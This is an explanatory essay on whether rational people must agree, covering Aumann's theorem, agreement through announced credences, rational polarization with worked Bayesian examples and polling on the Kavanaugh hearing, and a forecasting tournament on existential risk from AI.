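In the theorem, the children are possible states of the world, and those with glasses are the states in which the event happens. Ann's classes are groups of states that she can't tell apart. She knows which group the true state is in, but not which member of the group it is. Bob's teams are the groups that he can't tell apart. The proof then goes as follows:

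1. If the two credences are common knowledge, there is a set of states that contains the true one and consists of whole groups of Ann's and also of whole groups of Bob's. This set is the school.
2. Ann has the same credence, *a*, in every one of her groups in the set. Otherwise her credence wouldn't be common knowledge. So the event has probability *a* in the set as a whole.
3. By the same reasoning about Bob's groups, the event has probability *b* in the set as a whole.
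4. Ann and Bob have the same prior, so they give the event the same probability in the set. Therefore *a* = *b*.

People rarely have common knowledge in this strict sense, but a version of the theorem holds without it. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) defines how close two people are to having common knowledge of each other's credences, and proves that the closer they are, the less they can disagree. The common prior in step 4 is harder to do without.

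### Agreeing by announcing credences

Aumann's theorem applies to people who already have common knowledge of each other's credences. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how two people with a common prior could acquire that knowledge. The two people take turns announcing their current credence and nothing else. After each announcement, the listener rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced a different number. If there are finitely many possible states, they eventually have no more to rule out. Their credences are then common knowledge, so they agree.

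Suppose a ball has landed in one of nine numbered slots, all equally likely, and Ann and Bob want to know whether it is in one of two slots, 3 or 4. In fact it is in slot 1. Ann can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Bob can tell only whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. Each knows which groups of slots the other can tell apart, but not what the other has seen.

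Ann knows that the ball is in slot 1, 2 or 3. One of those slots counts, so her credence is 1/3. Bob knows that it is in slot 1, 2, 3 or 4, and two of those count, so his credence is 1/2.

| Announcement | Slots it rules out | Slots left for anyone who has heard only the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
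| Ann: 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | None | 1 to 3 |

Ann's first announcement doesn't change Bob's credence, because he already knew that the ball wasn't in 7, 8 or 9. Bob's reply doesn't change hers either, because she had already excluded 5 and 6. But if the ball had been in slot 4, she would have started with 4, 5 and 6, and Bob's reply would have ruled out 5 and 6 and made her certain. So when she says 1/3 again, Bob learns that the ball isn't in slot 4. That leaves him with 1, 2 and 3, and he moves to 1/3.

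Bob changed his mind because Ann still said a third after hearing him say a half. Until his last announcement, a bystander might have thought that neither was listening to the other.

The apparent deadlock can last much longer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two rational people could repeat two different credences for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In 2023 they proved that almost any finite list of credences could be the start of a rational conversation. For instance, two people could both say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4. The one exception is that if either person announces complete certainty, the other must agree at once. So a transcript of people repeating themselves does not show that they are irrational or that they will never agree. But fitting the theory is no evidence that the speakers are rational either, since nearly any transcript would fit it.

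Ann and Bob agree on 1/3 without finding out where the ball is. They couldn't have done better by telling each other everything, because together they know only that it is in 1, 2 or 3. In other cases people agree too early. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in secret. Both roll a six. Each has a credence of 1/6 that the dice match, and they could keep announcing this to each other without learning anything. If they showed each other the dice, they would be certain at once that the dice match.

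The same review points out that these conversations are not much like haggling. Suppose a coin is biased to land on one side 90 per cent of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Somebody flips it twice. Ann and Bob each see one flip, chosen at random, and don't know whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so each has a credence of 0.9 that the coin favours heads. When Ann announces 0.9, Bob infers that she saw heads too, perhaps on the other flip, and moves to about 0.94. If they had averaged their credences, as the equal weight view recommends for peers, they would have stayed at 0.9.

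### How long agreement takes

Even rational people might never agree in practice if the conversation took a thousand years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find that this was the problem, and proved the opposite. For two people with a common prior to have at least a probability of 1 − δ of being within ε of each other, they need at most

1 ÷ (δ × ε²) messages.

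Aaronson's example is the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. Suppose two people want at least a 3/4 chance that their estimates will end up within 1/4 of each other. They need at most 64 messages. For a 95 per cent chance of being within 0.1, they need at most 2,000. These limits don't depend on how much either person knows, so they are the same for an expert with forty years of data and somebody who has read one article.

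The proof measures how informative a person's credences are by the average of their squares. For a claim that is true half the time, someone who knows nothing about it always has a credence of 0.5, so the average is 0.25. Someone who always knows the answer has a credence of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so the average is 0.5. Until the two people reach the agreement they want, each message raises this average by more than δ × ε². The average can't go above 1, so they reach that agreement within 1 ÷ (δ × ε²) messages.

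Aaronson calculates the chance of agreement from the prior that the two people share. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, he can't guarantee that they will agree, only that both will enter the conversation expecting to. He notes that in this respect the conversation is very unlike a real argument.

In another of his examples, Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance. If they have a common prior, Alice should expect that when she tells Bob her estimate, he will move, on average, to 90 per cent. Most people would guess that he would move only a few points, out of politeness. But Bob's new estimate will take account of everything he can learn from her number as well as what he already knew. If Alice could predict that this better-informed estimate would be lower than hers, she should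 already have lowered her own.

Aaronson also asked whether people with limited computing power could hold such conversations. He found a way for them to imitate perfectly rational speakers so well that nobody could tell the difference. But the number of steps grows exponentially with a quantity that is about 262,000 in the sea-level case. Aaronson admits that this isn't practical, though he expects that others could improve on it.

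### Doing without perfect rationality

Since 2024, computer scientists have proved similar results under weaker assumptions about the reasoners. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the assumptions of rationality and a common prior with *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts.

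In the researchers' example, a doctor works with a computer model on a new case every day. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. They take turns giving a probability that the patient has a disease until their numbers are close enough, and then both receive the right answer. The researchers require each to be calibrated even on the days when the other has just given a particular number. For example, on the days when the doctor gave 0.7 straight after the model gave 0.4, 70 per cent of the patients should turn out to have the disease.

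This condition is enough to recover Aaronson's limit. Over enough cases, the doctor and the model come within 1/4 of each other in at most 64 rounds on at least three quarters of the days. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either's first ones. The researchers show how to convert any prediction method into one that meets the condition, and prove that perfectly rational people with a correct prior would meet it anyway.

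They also consider a doctor who only names the treatment she favours. She and the model count as agreeing when each rates the other's choice nearly as good as its own. If "nearly as good" means within 1/4 on a scale from 0 to 1, they agree within 16 rounds on three quarters of the days.

People who agree may still not have combined what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which they will. Roughly, whenever the two sets of information together would improve a prediction, at least one of them must improve it a little by itself. The two dice don't meet this condition, because knowing only one roll doesn't help anyone guess whether they match. When the condition holds, the final predictions are about as good as the best that a certain class of methods could make from both sets of information.

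People's reported credences can also be misleading. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) had language models solve mazes together when each could see only part of the maze. Models that stated probabilities often did no better than models that only proposed a move, but they consistently improved when the researchers corrected the probabilities for biases such as overconfidence, underconfidence, and a tendency to drift towards whatever the previous speaker said. People who give in out of politeness may cause the same problem, since a listener can't tell how much of their stated credence comes from evidence.

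These results are more realistic than Aumann's, but they don't help much with disputes about standards. Each day's outcome shows whether the doctor or the model was closer, and over many cases this record corrects them both. Henry and Richard get no such feedback about the age of the Earth. If they had a long series of similar questions with answers that both accepted, they would already have an independent check on their methods, and their disagreement wouldn't be deep in Lynch's sense.

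### Why a clash of standards escapes the theorem

The two people in the earlier example, who read the same laboratory report, both started with a credence of 0.2 in an old Earth, but they did not share a prior in the sense Aumann's theorem requires. To share one, they would have had to give the same credence to every combination of claim and evidence.

| Possible state | Person who trusts laboratories | Person who doesn't |
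|---|---|---|
| Old Earth, laboratory reports a great age | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Old Earth, no such report | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Young Earth, laboratory reports a great age | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Young Earth, no such report | 0.72 | 0.08 |

In both columns, the two old-Earth states add up to 0.2. Once the laboratory reports a great age, only the first and third rows remain, and the credences are about 0.69 and 0.2, as before.

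Suppose they read the report together, and each knows how the other will interpret it. Their credences are then common knowledge, and neither has made a mistake. Announcing their credences gives neither of them new information, because each could already predict the other's. In step 4 of the proof, they would calculate the probability of an old Earth from different priors and get different answers. Shared evidence can sometimes bring people with different priors into agreement, but more reports of this kind won't.

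So the theorem doesn't refute the pessimists. Lynch's claim is about people whose basic principles differ. In Bayesian terms, such people have different likelihoods and therefore different priors. Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, show how little we can weaken the theorem's requirement of a common prior. Their version doesn't need a full common prior, but it still requires people to assign the same probabilities when they have the same information. The two readers of the report don't meet this condition, because they have the same information and assign different probabilities.

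People with a common prior would also avoid most misunderstandings. Aaronson notes that they would agree on how probable each reading of an ambiguous sentence is, and on how probable each way of weighing evidence is. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the disputes that interest the pessimists, or most of those that interest people who blame misunderstanding. It applies only to people who differ just in what they have seen, and the optimists are right about those people.

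Still, it may apply to more disputes than it seems to. If Henry distrusts laboratories because of what his pastor told him, then the apparent difference between his priors and Richard's may be a difference in information, and they might have had the same prior before either of them had heard of a laboratory.

### Whether reason demands a common prior

Aaronson takes this further by asking what caused the difference when two people say their priors differ. Whatever cause they name, such as their friends or their kindergarten teachers, we can go back to a time before it affected them. If we keep going back, the only differences left may be in their genes. Aaronson then asks how much confidence you should have in an opinion if you know that you would have held the opposite one with different genes.

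The regress assumes that people started with credences about everything and updated them by Bayes' rule. Children don't start out with a view on radiometric dating, and they probably learn how to weigh evidence at the same time as they learn what to believe. Henry and Richard may never have shared a prior about laboratories, because they may not have had one until their upbringings gave them different ones.

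Hanson's argument in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) doesn't depend on such a moment. He imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Suppose the first has a credence of 0.8 and the second 0.3, and they attribute the difference to their priors. Hanson asks the first astronomer to consider what she should have believed before she knew which prior she would get, which he calls her *pre-prior*. He thinks her actual prior should be her pre-prior updated on which priors she and everyone else received.

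Now suppose she thinks nature was just as likely to have given each of them the other's prior, whatever the size of the universe. Then she learns nothing about the universe from finding out who got which prior, so her pre-prior should lead her to the same credence either way. But her credence is 0.8 with her own prior and would have been 0.3 with the second astronomer's. To keep her 0.8, she has to believe that her prior is connected to the size of the universe in a way that his isn't.

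Hanson thinks people rarely have grounds for believing this about themselves. If genes make some people more optimistic than others, a woman may be more optimistic than her sister only because she happened to inherit a different gene, not because optimism was more accurate in her case. He concludes that rational people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

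Not everyone thinks reason requires people to share priors. Morris (1995) asks why economists let people differ in their preferences but not in their probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both from each person separately. One answer is that evidence can prove a credence wrong, but not a liking for coffee. But this shows only that some priors lead to more accurate beliefs than others, not that a person could have worked out which ones before seeing any evidence.

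A critic can also reject the pre-prior. Nobody has ever been without a prior, waiting to receive one, so it isn't obvious why our beliefs should be consistent with what we would have thought in that position. Hanson's best support for the idea is a case from William Talbott, in which you learn that your firm belief that fleas sing came from an experiment that altered people's brains. You would be irrational to keep the belief. That seems right, but you would be using the rest of your beliefs to judge the experiment. If you had to doubt your whole prior at once, you would have nothing left to judge its origins with. Richard can accept that he would have believed in a young Earth if he had grown up in Henry's house, and add that he would then have been wrong. Hanson would probably treat their different upbringings as different information, which they could share. But Richard and Henry might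 still disagree about how much weight to give that information.

Even if Hanson's condition is correct, it doesn't determine which prior people should have. The astronomers would learn that at least one of them has to change, but not whether they should meet at 0.5 or somewhere else.

Hanson's conclusion also has an exception for people who disagree about where their priors came from, and Henry and Richard probably do. Henry may believe that God gives people the ability to recognise the truth of scripture. If so, he thinks his prior is connected to the truth in a way that Richard's isn't, which meets Hanson's condition. Richard thinks Henry's trust in the book came from his parents. To settle this dispute, they would need to agree on what counts as evidence about God.

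The argument challenges Ruth and Carl more, who disagree about how much statistics should count against parents' reports that a vaccine harmed their children. Both would probably accept that temperament and upbringing affect how much a person trusts numbers or personal stories. If Carl admits that he could easily have had Ruth's attitude, for reasons unrelated to the vaccine's safety, he needs some other reason to rely on his own. Ruth needs one too, but she can point to past cases in which personal stories misled doctors and trials corrected the mistake, and Carl may accept some of those.

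## Can the same evidence drive rational people further apart?

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who start from different priors will make increasingly similar predictions about future evidence, provided that they keep updating on the same evidence by Bayes' rule and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Aumann's theorem, by contrast, requires a common prior.

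*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the example of two people who disagree about a coin's bias and watch the same flips. Suppose Ann starts out as if she had already seen eight heads and two tails, and Bob as if he had seen two heads and eight tails. They then watch a long series of flips, 60 per cent of which land heads.

| Flips they have watched | Ann's credence that the next flip is heads | Bob's credence |
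|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.596 |

If Bob had been certain that the coin was fair, he would have given zero probability to every other bias. After 600 heads in a thousand flips, he would still expect half of the next thousand to be heads. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) includes a proof that agreement of this kind essentially requires the condition.

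The theorem describes what happens as the evidence grows without limit, but not how long agreement takes. Suppose Bob is almost sure that the coin is fair, but thinks there is a one in a million chance that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. If the coin is biased in this way, he will need roughly 700 flips just to think the two possibilities equally likely. People who disagree about what caused a war can't collect repeated observations like this, because the war started only once.

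Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, add that the theorem only describes what each person should expect. Given her own probabilities, Ann should be certain that she and Bob will come to agree, but they may not if the world turns out in a way to which she gave zero probability.

### One reporter, two readers

Now suppose Ann and Bob each have a credence of 0.5 that the council plans to close their library. A local reporter keeps writing that it does. Ann thinks the reporter is right 80 per cent of the time, but Bob thinks she is right only 40 per cent of the time, because he believes people on the council like to mislead her. She uses a different contact for each report, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely.

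Ann thinks each report is four times as likely if the council plans to close the library as if it doesn't (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so each one multiplies her odds that the plan is real by four. Bob thinks each report is only two thirds as likely if the plan is real as if it isn't (0.4 ÷ 0.6), so he takes each one as slight evidence that the library is safe.

| Reports they have read | Ann's credence in the closure | Bob's credence |
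|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.12 |

Ann and Bob have both applied Bayes' rule correctly, as did the two readers of the laboratory report. The distrustful reader of that report kept his original belief, but Bob thinks the reporter is wrong more often than right, so every new report moves his belief further from Ann's.

Psychologists have often treated such splits as a sign of bias. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies about whether it deters crime, and both became more convinced of their original views. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, replied that some such cases are consistent with Bayes' rule. The same evidence moves two people in opposite directions when one thinks it more probable if the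 claim is true and the other thinks it more probable if the claim is false. People could therefore split without reasoning badly. To judge whether the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned badly, we would need to know what they believed about the studies beforehand and whether they had good reason to believe it.

Ann and Bob don't contradict the theorem, because they don't meet its condition. If the council plans to close the library, Ann is certain that about 80 per cent of a very long series of reports would say so, and Bob is certain that about 40 per cent would. If it doesn't, she expects 20 per cent and he expects 60. Each gives zero probability to the long-run patterns the other expects, even though both began with a credence of 0.5 in the closure.

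Neither should be so certain. If the reporter wrote the same thing a hundred times, both would have seen something they thought almost impossible. A sensible person would then ask questions about the reporter rather than keep counting her reports.

### Checking the reporter's record

Suppose Bob is now unsure how accurate the reporter is, and thinks it equally likely that she is right 80 per cent of the time or 40 per cent. He looks up 20 of her old stories about council decisions that have since been publicly carried out or dropped. She was right in 16 of them.

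Each story she got right is twice as probable if her rate is 80 per cent as if it is 40 (0.8 ÷ 0.4). Each one she got wrong is a third as probable (0.2 ÷ 0.6). Bob multiplies these together:

2¹⁶ × (1/3)⁴ = 65,536 ÷ 81 ≈ 809

The record therefore favours 80 per cent by about 809 to 1. When Bob reconsiders her five reports about the library, his credence in the closure rises to about 0.999, the same as Ann's.

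For them to get there, Bob needed only some questions he already considered settled and some willingness to be wrong about the reporter. He and Ann didn't have to argue about the library, and he didn't have to take her word for anything. If he had given the higher rate just one chance in a thousand, the same record would have raised his credence in it to about 0.45, and another 20 stories like these would have raised it above 0.99. If he had given the higher rate no chance, no record could have changed his mind.

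Bob could also object that the old stories were about roadworks and parking, where nobody on the council had a reason to lie. A source can be accurate on most subjects and biased on one. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that people who are uncertain about a source's bias, and disagree about it, can stay apart or move further apart in their opinions even if they share plenty of public information. Bob's objection is good if he can explain why the library is different, but otherwise he is probably protecting his first opinion.

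### When both sides allow for doubt

Bob's willingness to doubt himself helped here, but two people who both allow for some doubt about their evidence may still disagree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that a very small doubt about how to interpret evidence can leave people with a large and permanent disagreement.

One of their examples is a country that may have a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive traces at one site are evidence of a programme, and traces at three sites are stronger evidence. But if inspectors find traces everywhere they look, they should start to suspect their instruments, or something in the local rock. More of the same evidence can therefore stop supporting a claim, and two people may disagree about when that happens.

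Their main example is more abstract, but we can restate it using a river. Ann and Bob want to know whether the river is polluted, and they see the results of an endless series of tests. Ann thinks that almost exactly 80 per cent of the tests will be positive if the river is polluted, and 20 per cent if it is clean. Bob's figures are 78 and 22. Both also allow a tiny chance that the tests are worthless, in which case any share of them could be positive, whether or not the river is polluted. Before the tests, Ann's credence that the river is polluted is 1/3 and Bob's is 2/3.

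Suppose the share of positives settles at 80 per cent. Ann becomes almost certain that the river is polluted. Bob expected 78 or 22 per cent, and after enough tests he can't attribute the difference to chance, so he concludes that the tests are worthless and returns to his original probability of 2/3. If the share had settled at 78 per cent, Bob would have become almost certain and Ann would have returned to 1/3. If it had settled at a value neither expected, both would have returned to their original probabilities. In every case their probabilities end up at least 1/3 apart. Both can predict this disagreement in advance, because each expects to learn the truth and expects the other not to learn it.

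Ann and Bob now both expect 80 of the next 100 tests to be positive, so they have the agreement about future evidence that Blackwell and Dubins promised. But they wanted to know about the river, and they still disagree about that. Henry and Richard could likewise agree on what every laboratory would report about every rock and still disagree about how old the rocks were.

This is less worrying in practice than it sounds. After a few hundred tests, Bob couldn't tell 80 per cent from 78, and he would be about as sure as Ann that the river was polluted. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the doubts are small enough, people's beliefs will stay close together for a long time, even if they eventually separate. If people think large errors in their assumptions are extremely improbable, as they would on a normal bell curve, the disagreement shrinks away as the doubts get smaller. This doesn't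 happen if they think large errors are only fairly improbable. So a real community with limited evidence might agree for as long as anyone cares about the question, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Nielsen and Stewart find that disagreement can also last if we slightly relax the condition that neither person rules out what the other thinks possible. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 0.1 to a coin being exactly fair, and spreads the rest evenly over all the other possible biases. Bob spreads all of his probability evenly, so each exact bias, including exactly fair, gets a probability of zero. If the coin is fair, both will come to expect heads about half the time as they see more flips. But Ann will become more and more certain that the coin is exactly fair, while Bob remains certain that it isn't.

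They prove that this pattern is general. As long as the shared evidence would eventually settle every question the two people have, Ann should give a probability of 0.9 that they will come to agree about everything, 0.1 that they will end up in total disagreement about something, and zero to anything in between. The example isn't alarming in itself, because nobody who bets on the coin would ever notice the dispute about exact fairness. But it supports their complaint that people treat the theorem as if reason alone guaranteed agreement, when the theorem also depends on an assumption about priors that reason doesn't obviously require.

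### Closer overall but further apart on the question

People never have endless evidence, and with a limited amount, a single observation can create a disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart adapt an example from earlier work. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.1 that there was once life on Mars, and Bob has a credence of 0.9. Their friend tosses a fair coin and wins a bet if it lands heads and there was life, or if it lands tails and there wasn't. Before the toss, Ann and Bob both think he has a 0.5 chance of winning. After they see the coin land heads, Ann thinks his chance is 0.1 and Bob thinks it is 0.9.

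The coin toss linked the bet, on which they had agreed, to a question about Mars on which they already disagreed. It gave them no evidence about Mars. Anyone who saw only their opinions about the bet would think that one coin toss had moved two reasonable people to opposite extremes.

Freeborn (2024) studies this question in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, using a model of networks of linked beliefs. The people in his model see the same evidence, agree about how each belief bears on the others, and differ only in their starting credences. In one example, they use a barometer that may be faulty to judge whether the air pressure is low. They agree that a working barometer gives the right reading 90 per cent of the time, and that a faulty one gives the wrong reading 90 per cent of the time.

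Suppose Ann trusts the barometer, Bob doesn't, and both think the pressure is probably low. The barometer then shows low pressure.

| Belief | Ann before | Ann after | Bob before | Bob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pressure is low | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| The barometer works | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Bob had expected low pressure, so he expected a faulty barometer to show high. When it shows low, he has to trust the barometer more or his view of the weather less, and he does some of both. The gap between him and Ann falls from 0.80 to 0.74 on whether the barometer works, but grows from 0.10 to 0.51 on whether the pressure is low, which is the question they cared about. Across all questions about the barometer and the pressure together, such as whether the pressure is low *and* the barometer works, the largest gap falls from 0.80 to 0.74, so by that measure they are closer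 overall.

Freeborn also simulated 40 people with random starting beliefs about the pressure and the barometer, and gave them 20 pieces of evidence about the barometer's reading. They formed two camps: one trusted the barometer and thought the pressure was low, and the other held the opposite beliefs. With a longer chain of beliefs, including whether barometers of that type are reliable, they formed four camps. He proves that people in such a model should never *expect* their beliefs as a whole to move further apart when they learn something together, though a surprising result might still have that effect.

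Camps like these look like tribalism, but the people in Freeborn's model don't copy their friends or discount their opponents. Real people do both, as he acknowledges, so his model shows one possible cause of such camps but not how common it is. Real people may also disagree about how their beliefs are linked, which his model rules out. The split lasts only while the evidence is incomplete. If Ann and Bob compared the barometer with one they both knew to be accurate, they would find out whether it worked, and then they would agree about the weather too.

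People can also split on several questions at once. In an example from *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025), two voters learn only that the best economic policy and the best immigration policy are either both liberal or both conservative. The first voter had leaned liberal on each question with a credence of 0.625, which rises to 0.75. The second had leaned conservative on each with the same credence, which also rises to 0.75. Because the two answers are now known to match, each voter's leaning on one question strengthens their leaning on the other. Danenberg proves that a split like this can survive endless evidence only if that evidence could never distinguish the truth from some alternative.

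### The Kavanaugh hearing

On 27 September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford told a US Senate committee that Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, had sexually assaulted her when they were both in high school. Kavanaugh denied it to the same committee that day. Marist Institute pollsters asked Americans who was telling the truth, first a few days before the hearing and again on 1 October. Marist Poll's *Kavanaugh Hearings, Oct 2018* (2018) gives the national results, and Wu's *NBC/PBC NewsHour/Marist polls on Kavanaugh's confirmation* (2018) gives the answers by party.

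| Group | Believed Ford | Unsure | Believed Kavanaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults, before | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| All adults, after | 45% | 22% | 33% |
| Democrats, before | 56% | 37% | 8% |
| Democrats, after | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Republicans, before | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| Republicans, after | 8% | 17% | 76% |

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026), a study of persuasion on an internet forum, uses the Kavanaugh hearing to illustrate how shared evidence can rationally widen a disagreement. Suppose a Democrat thought that women rarely invent accusations of sexual assault, and a Republican thought that this accusation was a political manoeuvre. When Kavanaugh lost his temper, the Democrat could take it as a sign of guilt, and the Republican as the natural anger of an innocent man. Each would be treating the hearing as Ann and Bob treated the reporter.

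The polls fit that explanation, but the figures would have been much the same if people had believed whatever suited their party. To tell the difference, the pollsters would have had to ask how likely people thought such testimony would be if the charge were true, how likely if it were false, and whether they had good grounds for those estimates.

We also don't know whether people saw the same evidence. In Marist Poll's *Kavanuagh Crisis* (2018), conducted before the hearing, only 58 per cent of respondents said they planned to pay attention to the hearing. Many of the others probably heard about it from commentators they already agreed with. The two polls also used separate samples, so they can't show how any individual's view changed. Most of the movement seems to have come from undecided people who took their own party's side. Among Republicans who had an opinion, the share who believed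 Kavanaugh was about nine in ten both before and after the hearing.

Some Republicans may have told pollsters that they believed Kavanaugh as a way of supporting him, whatever they thought of the evidence. In the same earlier poll, 54 per cent of Republicans thought the Senate should confirm him even if the charge was true. Democrats who opposed the nomination for other reasons had a similar motive to say that they believed Ford.

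A further problem arises if people could have predicted which way they would move. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* explains that Bayes' rule doesn't allow foreseeable shifts, so a Republican who knew that the hearing would leave him surer of Kavanaugh should have been surer already. Ann doesn't have this problem, because she doesn't know what the reporter will write next. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable splits can be rational, but he has to give up some standard Bayesian assumptions. The pollsters didn't ask people to predict their own reactions, so the figures don't show whether the shifts were predictable.

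### Which disputes more evidence should settle

More testimony of the same kind would probably not have brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, just as a sixth report about the library wouldn't have helped Bob. A diary or dated photograph might have done more if both sides trusted it for reasons unrelated to the hearing. For example, they could agree that a camera's clock was accurate without first agreeing about Kavanaugh.

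So more evidence should settle a dispute when the two sides can test their sources on questions whose answers they already agree on. Bob could do this with the reporter's old stories. Doctors who disagree about a new blood test can try it on patients whose diagnosis is already certain. A few dozen such results can outweigh strong initial distrust, unless one side is certain that the source is unreliable.

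The settled questions also have to be similar enough to the disputed one. Henry could accept that the method correctly dates lava from recorded eruptions and still distrust it for earlier times. He could treat radiocarbon dating the same way, though the chemists James Arnold and Willard Libby tested it successfully in 1949 on wood from Egyptian tombs of known age. If evil forces are using the method to hide the truth about creation, as he thinks, they would have no reason to interfere with the date of a coffin. Richard can ask why anyone should believe in deceivers who leave no trace wherever people can check. If Henry's answer comes from the book, they are arguing about the book again, and more dates won't help.

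When two people have no suitable record of a source's accuracy, they can sometimes make one. If Bob had thought the reporter's old stories were too different from the one about the library, he and Ann could have picked ten upcoming council decisions that he thought were similar, written down what the reporter said about each, and waited to see how many the reporter got right.

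## Do experts agree after months of structured argument?

Ann and Bob could settle their argument about the reporter by waiting for ten council decisions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried something similar with much harder questions. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, it asked 169 people how likely pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence (AI) or other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity. Some questions would have answers within two or three years, but others were about the year 2100.

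Eighty of the participants were *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate probability forecasts. The other 89 were experts, including published AI researchers, graduate students in biology and people who study threats to humanity for a living.

### Four months of persuasion

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved on to mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers gave prizes for explanations that helped others forecast well. Nobody could yet score a forecast about 2100, so for those questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, which gave participants a reason to understand people they disagreed with.

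The two groups still finished far apart on AI.

| What AI causes by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been patient Bayesians weighing evidence about the future. It is less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when nobody could prove them wrong for decades. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts.

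That overestimate is a misunderstanding, much like the one between Democrats and Republicans about political violence. But the rest of the evidence has another explanation. Someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 will also make an extreme forecast for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2024. Bayesians can share all their arguments and still disagree if they have different priors about how much such arguments prove.

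Several participants blamed the tournament's format. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and that it achieved little after the first couple of weeks. Damien Laird saw fewer comments as the months went on. Another participant said only about a third of his team had joined the discussion. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and doubted that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was enough to absorb them.

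The experts also had more contact with the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42 per cent of them had attended one of its meetings, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

If the critics are right, we can learn little from the tournament about conflicting standards of evidence, because people can't accept or reject an argument they haven't understood. To learn more, the organisers needed to check whether each side understood the other and ask both sides what would change their minds.

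### Passing for an opponent and finding a crux

People who argue for pleasure had already invented informal ways of doing both. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the *ideological Turing test*, named after Alan Turing's proposed test of whether a machine could pass for a person in a written conversation. For example, Ruth would write an essay defending Carl's view of vaccines. Judges would read it alongside essays by people who hold that view, and Ruth would pass if they couldn't tell which was hers.

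Ruth could pass the test without finding Carl's reasons at all persuasive, just as a good actor can play a believer. The woman in Kappel's example, who understands her opponent completely but keeps her own view, would probably pass too. So passing can rule out some kinds of misunderstanding, but it gives no reason to expect agreement.

Instructors at the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, developed a method called *double crux*. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main dispute, and a double crux would do this for both sides. For example, Ann wants to close the high street to cars because she thinks the shops would gain customers, and Bob opposes it because he thinks they would lose them. If each would switch sides if they were wrong about the shops, they can look into what happened to shops in similar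 towns that closed their high streets, instead of arguing about cars.

If Bob is really worried about disabled drivers, the shops are a crux for Ann only. The method also needs a question that both people know how to answer. Whether the holy book is reliable might be a crux for both Henry and Richard, but they disagree about how to find out.

An *adversarial collaboration* is a formal study in which opponents first show that they can describe each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what kind of evidence would move each of them towards the other.

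### Eight weeks on one question

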